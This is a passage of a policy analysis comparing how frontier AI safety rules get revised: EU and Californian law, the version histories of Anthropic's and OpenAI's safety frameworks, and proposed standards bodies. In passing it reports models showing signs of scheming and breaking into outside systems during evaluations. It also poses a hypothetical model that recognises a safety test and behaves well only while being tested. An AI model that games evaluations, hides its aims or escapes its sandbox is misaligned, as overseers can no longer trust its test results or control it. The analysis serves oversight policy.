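| Time | 3 to 6 months after adoption, plus drafting | 250 days for the *Digital Omnibus* | About 12 months after the recommendation |
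| Fixed date for considering a change | None | Review of the whole Act by August 2029, then every four years | Every January |

The estimate for California assumes an ordinary bill, which passes by autumn and takes effect the following January, as SB 53 did. If the legislature accepted a new threshold every year, the average evidence age would be at least

12 + 12/2 = 18 months.

If the Commission also changed its threshold every year and needed six months for drafting and consultation before the minimum objection period, the figure for the EU would be

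6 + 3 + 12/2 = 15 months.

The gap is smaller than the difference in legal power suggests, because whether anyone makes a change matters more. California's legislators may ignore the department, since they have many other bills to consider and companies can lobby against this one. But they will receive a recommendation each year, and if they do nothing, voters and journalists can see that they were told. The Commission can leave its threshold unchanged for years without explaining why.

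California's arrangement also makes it difficult to weaken the law quietly. If an agency could raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 in a technical notice, it could exempt some developers with hardly anyone noticing. A bill to do the same needs recorded votes. The drawback is that a loophole stays open for at least a year after the department finds it, and longer if the bill to close it fails.

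Singer, Bateman and colleagues note that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Any state that copies California's definitions will have to decide separately whether to copy California's later updates. If some states don't, a developer could face different thresholds in different states, even though they all started from the same text.

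## Living documents written by the companies they bind

The EU's Code and California's SB 53 both leave each developer to write many of its own risk management rules. Developers do this in frontier safety frameworks, documents that identify the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to train or release without more safeguards, and describe those safeguards. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), a company also commits to stop scaling up or releasing its models if the safeguards seem insufficient.

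Anthropic published the first such safety framework in September 2023. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write one, and at least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to the UK government's second Key Update. These frameworks are living documents, like WHO's guideline on COVID-19 drugs, but the developer that writes one also has to follow it and pay for the safeguards.

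### The companies' case for flexible texts

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specified some tests in advance and set numbers for how to run them, such as setting aside 1% of compute for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic dropped such details 13 months later. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand, and that specific methods may become outdated when researchers discover something new. OpenAI's preferred coding tests did not last long, which supports this argument.

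The case is weaker for safeguards. Anthropic no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low enough, and it concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as a strong argument. But a rule about who can copy a model's weights should last longer than a test score, and an inspector can check it. Pistillo cites advice from Britain's science department that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached a threshold, but two inspectors could easily disagree about whether an argument is strong.

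Leaving a framework unchanged causes problems too. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, when GPT-4 was the latest model available to the public. Pistillo points out that by early 2025 OpenAI had much more capable models, and tests had shown signs of scheming. The framework did not cover scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its developers.

### Nine versions of one policy

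Anthropic (2026) lists past versions of its policy on a public page and explains the changes. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. The table covers the eight revisions since then. Its entry for version 3.0 also draws on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, which compares that version with the earlier ones. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards that includes filters for dangerous requests, limits on access, and security controls.

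| Version | Reason Anthropic gave | Tightened or added | Loosened or removed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Lessons from the first year | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Three-month testing interval became six; fixed tests dropped; wider exception if rivals lack safeguards | None |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | None |
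| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Insider theft was not a major part of the risk | – | ASL-3 protection against sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Safeguards achieve less if rivals don't match them | Regular Risk Reports; a public roadmap of safety goals | Implied promise to pause; commitment to stronger security for future models | None |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Readers found the wording unclear | Mostly clarification | Mostly clarification | None |
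| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | None | An oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | – | None |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | To fit the threat better | Weapons threshold revised, direction unclear | Weapons threshold revised, direction unclear | None |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Trouble defining a threshold; sensitive information | Duty to disclose when it redacts a public report | Fewer staff see full reports; reports may omit the last 30 days | Unclear |

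The entries under "Notice" are inferred from dates. Anthropic's notes on versions 2.0 to 3.3 are each dated the day the version took effect, and the policy requires only that Anthropic publish a new version by that day.

Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. It came out 1,023 days after the first version, and the gaps between versions ranged from 27 days to 392. Weighting each gap by how long people had to rely on the text, the average time since the last revision was

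(392² + 167² + 44² + 286² + 37² + 27² + 27² + 43²) / (2 × 1,023) = 132 days.

If each version included evidence up to a month before publication, the evidence was on average a little over five months old. That is about the same as for the quick hypothetical body in the first section, and a small fraction of the age for the nuclear and shipping rules. As with WHO's guideline, though, most revisions reopened only a few passages.

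The Risk Reports that version 3.0 introduced should stay even more current. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, and each must cover the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The average evidence age should therefore be at most

1 + 6/2 = 4 months.

Because a company needs no outside agreement to change its own safety document, it can keep it current more easily than any international body can, but it can also weaken the document just as fast.

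### Rules that changed as they came due

Critics of company frameworks object that if a developer can change a rule when following it becomes burdensome, the rule only describes what the developer currently intends to do. The companies reply that they wrote their early commitments with little evidence about the risks and should correct them as they learn more.

Four of Anthropic's eight revisions loosened some rules and tightened others, one only loosened rules, one only tightened them, and two are hard to classify. But these counts are a poor guide to how much each change matters, so the circumstances in which Anthropic made the largest changes are more useful to examine.

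In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version:

- It had finished a round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the tasks that the policy specified for measuring autonomy, without updating the policy.
- It had left out some basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required.

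Version 2.0 dropped or relaxed three of the requirements that Anthropic had missed: the three-month interval, the prespecified tasks and the sixfold margin. This fits the critics' objection, but Anthropic also replied convincingly that it had found that testing every three months led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. The lapses were small, and outsiders know about them because Anthropic published them.

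On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal a model, from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. This may well be right, but the company cited no new evidence and could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard.

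In February 2026 Anthropic was also close to a threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to produce a case explaining the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had addressed them. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the duty to produce a case, and kept only a threshold for a much larger acceleration of AI research.

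The public still gets some of the information it would have had under the old rule. Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its more capable models, and the new Risk Reports include some of the same information. But the old rule would have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, whereas in a Risk Report it can conclude that the risk is high and still defend going ahead.

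Version 3.0 also dropped the policy's best-known promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. According to Williams and Freund, the promise was always conditional. The first version allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second allowed them whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

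Anthropic's main argument for this change in 2026 was that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its chance to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore removed the commitment before it had to obey it, because of the possible consequences of obeying it rather than because of poor evidence. The same reasoning led Anthropic to change protection against theft by states from its own commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry.

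Williams and Freund report that Anthropic had another reason. Because crossing a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, the old policy gave the company an incentive to decide that no model had crossed one. This problem is real, but it could also be an argument for letting someone else decide when a model has crossed a threshold, which would have removed the incentive and kept the safeguards.

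Later changes to the remaining threshold for AI research fit the companies' reply better. Version 3.0 set it at the point where AI could compress two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI systems improve, not the productivity of researchers. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective computing power, a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

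In version 3.4, Anthropic then addressed a case that the earlier wording had left open, in which AI tools double the pace of progress but something else, such as a chip shortage, cancels out the gain. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because overall progress would not be speeding up. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". This looks like an honest attempt to define something new, but it also means that AI could do a large share of the research without triggering any extra duty.

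Frequent revision also failed to keep an important risk, cyberattacks, in the policy. Earlier versions listed them as a capability under active assessment, but version 3.0 removed the references without explanation, and version 3.4 still had no threshold for them. By August, Anthropic had found evidence that its models had broken into real-world systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

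Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy but became more positive as they studied it. They compared the texts and Anthropic's explanations but did not score the versions. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its plans for future ones. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company wouldn't keep. But they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments and not the new reports.

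### OpenAI's framework when a model reached the top level

OpenAI first revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, 16 months after publishing it. The original sorted dangerous capabilities into four levels. The revision kept only High, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical, for those that could open new ones. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the revision, concedes that the two lower levels did little but argues that they helped people compare models.

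Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards. Company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) reported that the revision also allowed OpenAI to change its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are better than an unexplained exception, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

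The revised framework had a more immediate gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the new text, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level. OpenAI needed an answer 16 months later, when it determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The determination came soon after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had underestimated what the model responsible for the break-in could do, and so had not been monitoring it.

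OpenAI responded quickly. By 18 August it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power these models use.

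This is evidence against the strongest form of the critics' objection. OpenAI made its rules stricter just as they began to constrain it, and accepted high costs and delays. But this came after a public incident, when loosening the rules would have been very hard to defend.

OpenAI's September paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a large training run is safe before continuing it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

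OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, but by early December it didn't appear to have published a new edition. Its published rules were then spread across the 2025 framework, several web articles and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law. The articles have no stated procedure for changing them, so OpenAI might be able to allow five minutes instead of 35 seconds without issuing a new version of any document.

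### Making it harder to weaken a rule

Anthropic already does much of what a good change log requires. It numbers and dates each version, keeps the old ones online and usually explains its changes. For some smaller revisions, it also publishes a copy with the changes marked, but it did not do so for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most. A marked copy might be unreadable after a complete rewrite, but Anthropic could still have listed every commitment in the old version and stated whether it had kept, moved or removed each one. It would then have had to explain why it removed cyberattacks from the document.

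The log should also state whether each change tightens or loosens the policy. A simple test for loosening is whether the new text permits anything that the old text prohibited. By this test, version 2.2 loosened the policy, even though Anthropic described it as a minor revision to a footnote. So did version 3.4, which let the company show full Risk Reports to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for that change, since some of the information is very sensitive, so the test can only identify changes that need closer examination.

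Companies could be allowed to tighten their rules immediately but required to give notice before loosening them. With 60 days' notice, Anthropic's change of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 July, well after the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to protect the model against insiders, delay it, or ask openly for an exception. A standards body could get much the same result by judging each model against the version of the rules in force when its tests began. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework and their reasons within 30 days of the change, so the reasons may become public only after the company has used the new rule.

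The largest gap is the lack of outside approval. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it can't block a change to the policy. It would be easy to give the trust a veto over changes that loosen the policy, but this still wouldn't be outside approval, because the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

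About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its main procedures, but the check does not cover substantive outcomes. A company could therefore pass every year while its policy required less each time. OpenAI has invited four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards on its premises, with rules on conflicts of interest, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Groups like these could also review proposed changes to a framework, since they would know what a rule had required in practice. They would need to be able to publish an objection before the change took effect.

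Pistillo proposes that standards bodies, rather than companies, set some of the thresholds. They would list the smaller skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous, and every framework would refer to this list. Companies could not then redefine a threshold just as one of their models approached it, and the smaller skills would give earlier warning. But formal standards take years, so he suggests starting with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Its members would still be writing rules for themselves, but a company that wanted to loosen one would first have to persuade its competitors.

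## Testing proposed AI standards bodies against the cases

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves when to revise their safety frameworks. Lawmakers can instead write a review date into a rule at the start, before anyone knows who will benefit from the review. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the term planned adaptation for programmes that schedule a review from the start and gather new evidence for it. They examined 32 initiatives in US regulation, mostly environmental, health and safety, and found five that did both.

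More than half dropped out because the researchers couldn't confirm that the agency had carried out its plan, or because the plan involved no substantive change to a rule. Six of these were official promises to review existing rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had kept any of them. Some agencies changed rules without collecting new evidence, while others collected evidence but didn't change the rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its rules had worked, but its staff didn't know of any rule it had adjusted as a result.

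The survey was informal and covered only the United States up to 2009, so it may have missed some programmes. It still suggests that an agency's promise to review a rule is worth little unless someone outside the agency can insist on the review.

### What the five programmes had in common

The programmes covered air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The most developed example is air pollution, where Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for six pollutants every five years. EPA staff summarise the evidence, outside scientists check the summary, and other officials then consider whether to change the limit. EPA has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders, but those lawsuits would have had a weaker basis without a deadline.

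The reviews also changed what EPA measured. Its early limits covered all airborne particles. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to disease, EPA switched to limiting those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. An AI standards body may need the same freedom to replace training compute as a measure when it reviews its standards.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who change the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates US air accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight and critics accused the FAA and others of resisting the board's advice. The board can't change rules, but McCray and colleagues cite a finding that the authorities have implemented more than 80%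 of its recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report* is similarly independent of governments, but no regulator has to respond to it.

Keeping standards current also depends on funding. Expert panels reviewed American nutrition standards about every five years until their core funding ended in 1995, and after that only when they could find sponsors for a particular review. Many living medical reviews lapsed for similar reasons.

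A 2016 conference, summarised in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), extended planned adaptation to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. It is less clear what there is to review for frontier AI. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) find "significant ambiguity" about what to standardise, when, and who should do it. Several people offered answers in 2026.

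### The 2026 proposals

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called on the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI. He would model it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier class. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had been shown to work, models would have to pass it to be sold in the US.

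Hassabis wants the body to update its tests "perhaps quarterly to start" and replace those that no longer separate one model from another. If each set of tests took in evidence up to a month before it came out, the average evidence age would be

1 + 3/2 = 2.5 months,

which is about as good as WHO managed with its COVID-19 guideline.

The benchmarks that define the frontier class are more of a problem. Hassabis would update them to keep pace with AI capabilities, and models below the thresholds would be exempt. Suppose a model needs review this year because it can find serious software flaws. If the body raises the thresholds next year to follow the best models, another developer could release an equally capable model without review. That might be reasonable if defenders had fixed most of the flaws by then, but somebody should have to show that they had. A threshold meant to catch dangerous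 models should depend on what a model can do rather than how it ranks among current models.

Nine days later, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy replied in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that such a body should certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model's result on one benchmark at one time. Two of them had been senior AI advisers at US government agencies. They also want the body to admit that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence, and they want its charter to require it to revise its methods. Their proposal comes closest to planned adaptation because it combines a commitment to revise with a steady source of evidence.

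Certifying a developer's process avoids a lot of rewriting of standards, but a developer can follow an excellent process and still use a test that stopped working months ago. A certifier would therefore need to check whether the tests are still valid, using something like the benchmark reviews that Hassabis proposes, so the two ideas work better together than either does alone.

Nguyen and colleagues also worry that an industry-funded evaluator would resemble the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Under their plan, companies would pay for shared testing tools but not for defining what "safe" means. Companies would also have to give evaluators access to unreleased models they use internally. That access would have mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents did their damage during training and testing.

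### The companies go ahead

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies did not appear to have launched it by early December.

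Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the White House, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had advised President Trump against the idea.

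The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that it would also choose the benchmarks that determine which models it covers. Its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself or leave them to a centre in the US Commerce Department. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, and some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to new competitors.

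The companies modeled the authority on FINRA, but without a public supervisor it would lack one of FINRA's main features. Three companies can probably agree within weeks to add a test or drop one, and they do not appear to have announced who could stop them from dropping one. As Stan notes, they have not set out any enforcement powers.

Insurers could help enforce AI standards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that they take a company's audits against these standards into account, and perhaps make some standards a minimum condition for cover. One precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Insurers can change their conditions when a policy comes up for renewal, without waiting for a legislature to act. But this only works on companies that want the insurance, and the paper's lead author works for a firm that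 underwrites AI risks.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law, would give the job to a regulator instead. The regulator's standards could never fall below a level already set. If the standards in force didn't cover an imminent threat, the government could intervene under an emergency power, and the courts would promptly review the intervention. According to the summary in ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, the whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

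### The UN call, and which proposals are international

On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and called for independent, credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

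A year is long enough to write a voluntary text, since the EU's Code of Practice took nine months, but it would be very short for a treaty. The call doesn't yet include a procedure for updating whatever the states agree on. If negotiators leave that until the end, every new test may need another negotiation. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he won't be there to remind them.

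Of these proposals, only the UN framework is international from the start. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* also favours a system centred on the UN, and 21 countries and the EU called in September for international oversight of frontier AI. Hassabis hopes that an American body will lead to an international consensus. A foreign developer would have to pass its tests to sell in the United States, but foreign governments would have no vote on the tests. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments, which would not help other countries. The companies' authority is international only in that people all over the world use their products.

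It is much easier to agree on principles than on detailed standards. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten principles about two months after talks began in Scotland. The principles may last for years, but a reviewer would need something more detailed to check a developer against.

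### A head start for the consensus procedure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to speed up the ordinary standards process by doing some of the work beforehand. Its staff collect suggestions on a topic, publish an outline, turn it into a thorough draft and revise that in response to comments. They then submit this "zero draft" to a standards organisation as a proposal, so that its committee has a text to start from.

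NIST announced the pilot project in March 2025. It published its first full draft, on public documentation for AI models and datasets, in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. At the end of July its other draft, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline. That draft will offer a general framework rather than focus on specific test methods, which should help it last.

Drafting took up much of the extra time in the IAEA's slower projects, so NIST has picked a good stage to work on. But about 18 months passed between the project's launch and the end of that comment period. Unless the zero draft saves the committee at least that much time, the standard will come out later than if the committee had started in March 2025. Some of those months went into choosing topics, so later drafts may be quicker. In the 2026 slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on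 AI standards, leaves open whether the process will speed anything up.

The early start could also make the evidence older. If the committee accepts the draft's technical content without looking for newer studies, L in the evidence-age formula starts from the last evidence NIST considered rather than from the committee's own work.

The gain in participation is clearer, because anyone can email NIST a comment, whereas joining a standards committee takes time and often money. But a complete draft strongly influences what follows, so a country that joins only at the committee stage has to argue against text that an American agency has already discussed with everyone else.

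### The cases side by side

The times below are the minimum for a change unless the table gives another basis.

| Route | Who may change the text | Decision | Time | Force | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Safety Requirements | Board of Governors, after the committees and the Commission | Consensus, then Board approval | 31.5 months | Binds the IAEA's own work but few states | The evidence is old on publication |
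| SOLAS technical annex | Governments in the safety committee | Two-thirds vote, then tacit acceptance | 24 months | Every member that has not objected | Changes wait for a four-year cycle, and costly ones may stall |
| Ozone adjustments | All members | Consensus, or two thirds with separate majorities | 12 months, plus time for the meeting and notice | Every member | They can't add a new chemical |
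| Chemical weapons lists | Executive Council, or the Conference if a state objects | No objection, otherwise consensus or two thirds | About 12 months; 600 days the first time | Every member | For years nobody proposes a change |
| WHO's COVID-19 guideline | Expert panel | Consensus, or a vote | 36 to 72 days after a major trial | None | Old advice stands until someone reopens it |
| Key Updates | The chair, after consulting a panel | The chair decides | About 2 months after the latest evidence | None | Updates stop, and readers need not act on them |
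| European harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC, then the Commission | Consensus and a national vote, then listing | 41 months for the first | Presumption of conformity | Deadlines slip and the law has to wait |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs, then the Commission | The chairs decide, then the Commission assesses | 9 months for the first | Signatories only | Companies influence what "state of the art" means |
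| EU delegated act | The Commission | Adoption, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 3 to 6 months after adoption | Every provider it covers | The Commission leaves the power unused |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature | A bill, after a yearly recommendation | About 12 months after the recommendation | Developers above the thresholds | Legislators ignore the recommendation |
| Company frameworks | The company's board | Board approval | Weeks | The company, mostly by its own promise | The company loosens a rule as it comes due |

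The quickest routes produce texts that bind nobody, or only the company that wrote them. The delegated act is the main exception, but the Commission does not seem to have used it on the compute threshold. Several of these routes failed because nobody started the procedure, so a shorter one would not have helped.

### A required test fails on day 0

Suppose developers must run a specific test of how readily a model helps with cyberattacks before releasing it. A new model detects when it is being given this test and refuses to help only during the test. On day 0, an outside evaluator publishes proof of this. The test is now useless for this model and probably for later ones.

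The table shows how quickly each route could respond if a better test already existed and everyone accepted it, which is a generous assumption. Unless the table gives another date, somebody submits a formal proposal on day 30, and each body then takes the minimum time. To make the routes comparable, each one is free to change the test, although some of the real ones cover other matters. Dates are rounded to the nearest five days.

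| Route | Registers the fact | Changes the test | Binds anyone | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-style standard | Day 30 | Day 960 | Day 1,325 | Staff start on day 0; a national regulator takes a year to copy the text |
| European harmonised standard | Day 30 | Day 1,280 | Never directly, but it supports a binding law | The work takes as long as the first standard did |
| SOLAS-style annex | Day 30 | Day 215 | Day 760 | The committee meets on time and ignores the four-year cycle |
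| Ozone-style adjustment | Day 30 | Day 215 | Day 395 | The members meet on time and notice goes out at once |
| Chemical-weapons-style list | Day 30 | Day 210 | Day 390 | No state objects |
| EU-style delegated act | Day 30 | Day 215 | Day 305 to 395 | Drafting takes six months |
| Hassabis's proposed body | By day 90 | By day 90 | By day 90, if review is mandatory by then | It keeps to a quarterly schedule |
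| WHO-style living document | Day 15 | Day 35 to 70 | Never | The steering committee notices within two weeks |
| Key Update | Day 60 | Never | Never | The writers decide to publish one |
| EU-style code | Day 30 | No change needed | Day 0 in principle, for signatories | The AI Office notices within a month |
| Company framework | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30, for that company | The company acts on the evidence |

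The day-30 proposals are assumptions too, and probably optimistic. The treaties' waiting periods and the delegated act's objection period come from actual rules. The 36 to 72 days for a living document come from WHO's experience with two drugs, but WHO took much longer with sotrovimab.

If developers release one new frontier model every 91 days after day 0, four will come out before the ozone-style change binds anyone, compared with eight under the SOLAS-style annex and 14 under the IAEA-style standard. All of them could pass a test already known to be useless. In the European case, a developer that used the old test might keep its presumption of conformity until the Commission removed the standard from the list.

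The code's day-0 date is only a legal argument based on the phrase "state of the art". A signatory could reply that the evaluator's proof is weak or that no better test is ready, and nobody knows how long the AI Office would take to reject that reply.

Even Hassabis's body could miss the model that caused the trouble. Suppose that the discovery comes on the first day of a 30-day review, at a random point in a 90-day quarter. The next scheduled update then arrives after the model's release in

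(90 − 30)/90 = 2/3

of cases. The body would need a way to act between updates.

The assumption about the replacement test also leaves out a lot of work, because somebody has to build the test, check that it measures the right thing and make sure the model can't recognise it. If a SOLAS-style annex adopted a test as short-lived as SWE-bench Pro, the test would become compulsory more than a year after it stopped being useful.

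### Who starts a review, and when

A review can begin on a fixed date or after a particular event. A fixed date protects against neglect if someone can enforce it. EPA's reviews happened, though late, while the six American promises that no one seems to have enforced had no visible result. A fixed date is much less useful for a surprise like the one on day 0. The transportation safety board's investigators instead respond to each accident without waiting for the next scheduled review.

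An AI standards body probably needs both scheduled reviews of each test, perhaps every quarter, and a right for independent evaluators to demand a decision in between. That right would need limits, since a company could use it to attack a test that its rival had just passed. Requiring a demonstration that another laboratory can repeat would stop many weak complaints. The developer of the new model should be able to report a problem, but somebody else should decide whether the test still works.

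Expiry dates put more pressure on the people who revise a text. ARI's nine-year limit may suit an institution, because it makes Congress consider whether the arrangement has worked, but it would be far too long for a test. A deadlocked Congress could also end every duty in the law by failing to agree. It seems safer to let the technical details expire and keep the duties.

### When a test lapses

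Whether an expiry date on a test helps depends on what applies after it. If the duty to test disappears, developers have a reason to delay the replacement test. If the old test remains in force, reviewers go on collecting results that mean little. A third option could be to hold developers to a stricter requirement until the new test is ready, such as limiting access to the model or giving an outside evaluator extra time with it. Developers would then have a reason to help finish the new test.

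Hassabis wants the body to retire worn-out benchmarks, but he doesn't explain what developers should do between one test being retired and the next arriving. In the day-0 example, a default written into the parent text could apply a week after the proof came out. Governments would have agreed to it in advance, so nobody would need to wait until day 395. The body would still need to be able to cancel the default quickly if the proof turned out to be wrong. ARI's emergency power, which a court promptly reviews, is a possible model.

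The default also has to be mild enough that the body is willing to let it take effect. If one failed test stopped every release for six months, the people running the body would hesitate to declare any test a failure, much as Anthropic's old policy discouraged the company from deciding that a model had crossed a threshold. A limit on how widely developers may release a new model would do less harm if the body was mistaken, so the body could impose it sooner.

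### Tightening, loosening and dated editions

ARI's rule that standards never fall below an earlier level can prevent quiet weakening only when people can tell whether a new standard is lower, and often they can't. For example, the old test might allow a model to help with 5% of harmful requests, and the new one might allow 8% of much harder requests. One way to compare them is to run both on older models for which the original test still worked. If a model that failed the old test passes the new one, the change has probably loosened the standard.

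A complete ban on loosening would cause trouble anyway, because members of a body that could never relax a limit would be reluctant to set a cautious one while the evidence was thin, which is when caution is most useful. McCray and colleagues report that EPA's reviews led it to relax some limits as well as tighten others. As with company frameworks, loosening could be slower than tightening. For example, a body might tighten a requirement by a simple majority with 30 days' notice, but need a two-thirds majority and six months' notice to relax it.

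Peer review teams would need to keep the old tests along with the dated editions so they could judge a model by the rules in force when its developer tested it. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to fund a shared set of testing tools, which would make results from different evaluators easier to compare.

Hassabis would eventually have the body write tests that developers never see, so that they can't train their models to pass them. That makes sense, but outsiders then can't check whether this quarter's test is easier than the last. The body could publish a digital fingerprint of each test, a short code that would no longer match the test if anyone altered it, and release the test after retiring it. Anyone could then see whether a test had been weakened, though only some months after the models had passed it.

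### The case against speed

A standard that changes often may lose the respect of those who have to follow it. Officials told McCray and colleagues that reopening rules could look like flip-flopping and that their budgets barely covered new rules. It may also be unfair to make a company pay to comply with a rule that may soon disappear. The researchers suspect that many firms would rather have a badly designed rule than one that keeps changing and upsets their plans. This is a good objection to rewriting duties every quarter, but a weaker one to replacing a test, since a developer that changes its models several times a year can hardly expect the tests to stay the same.

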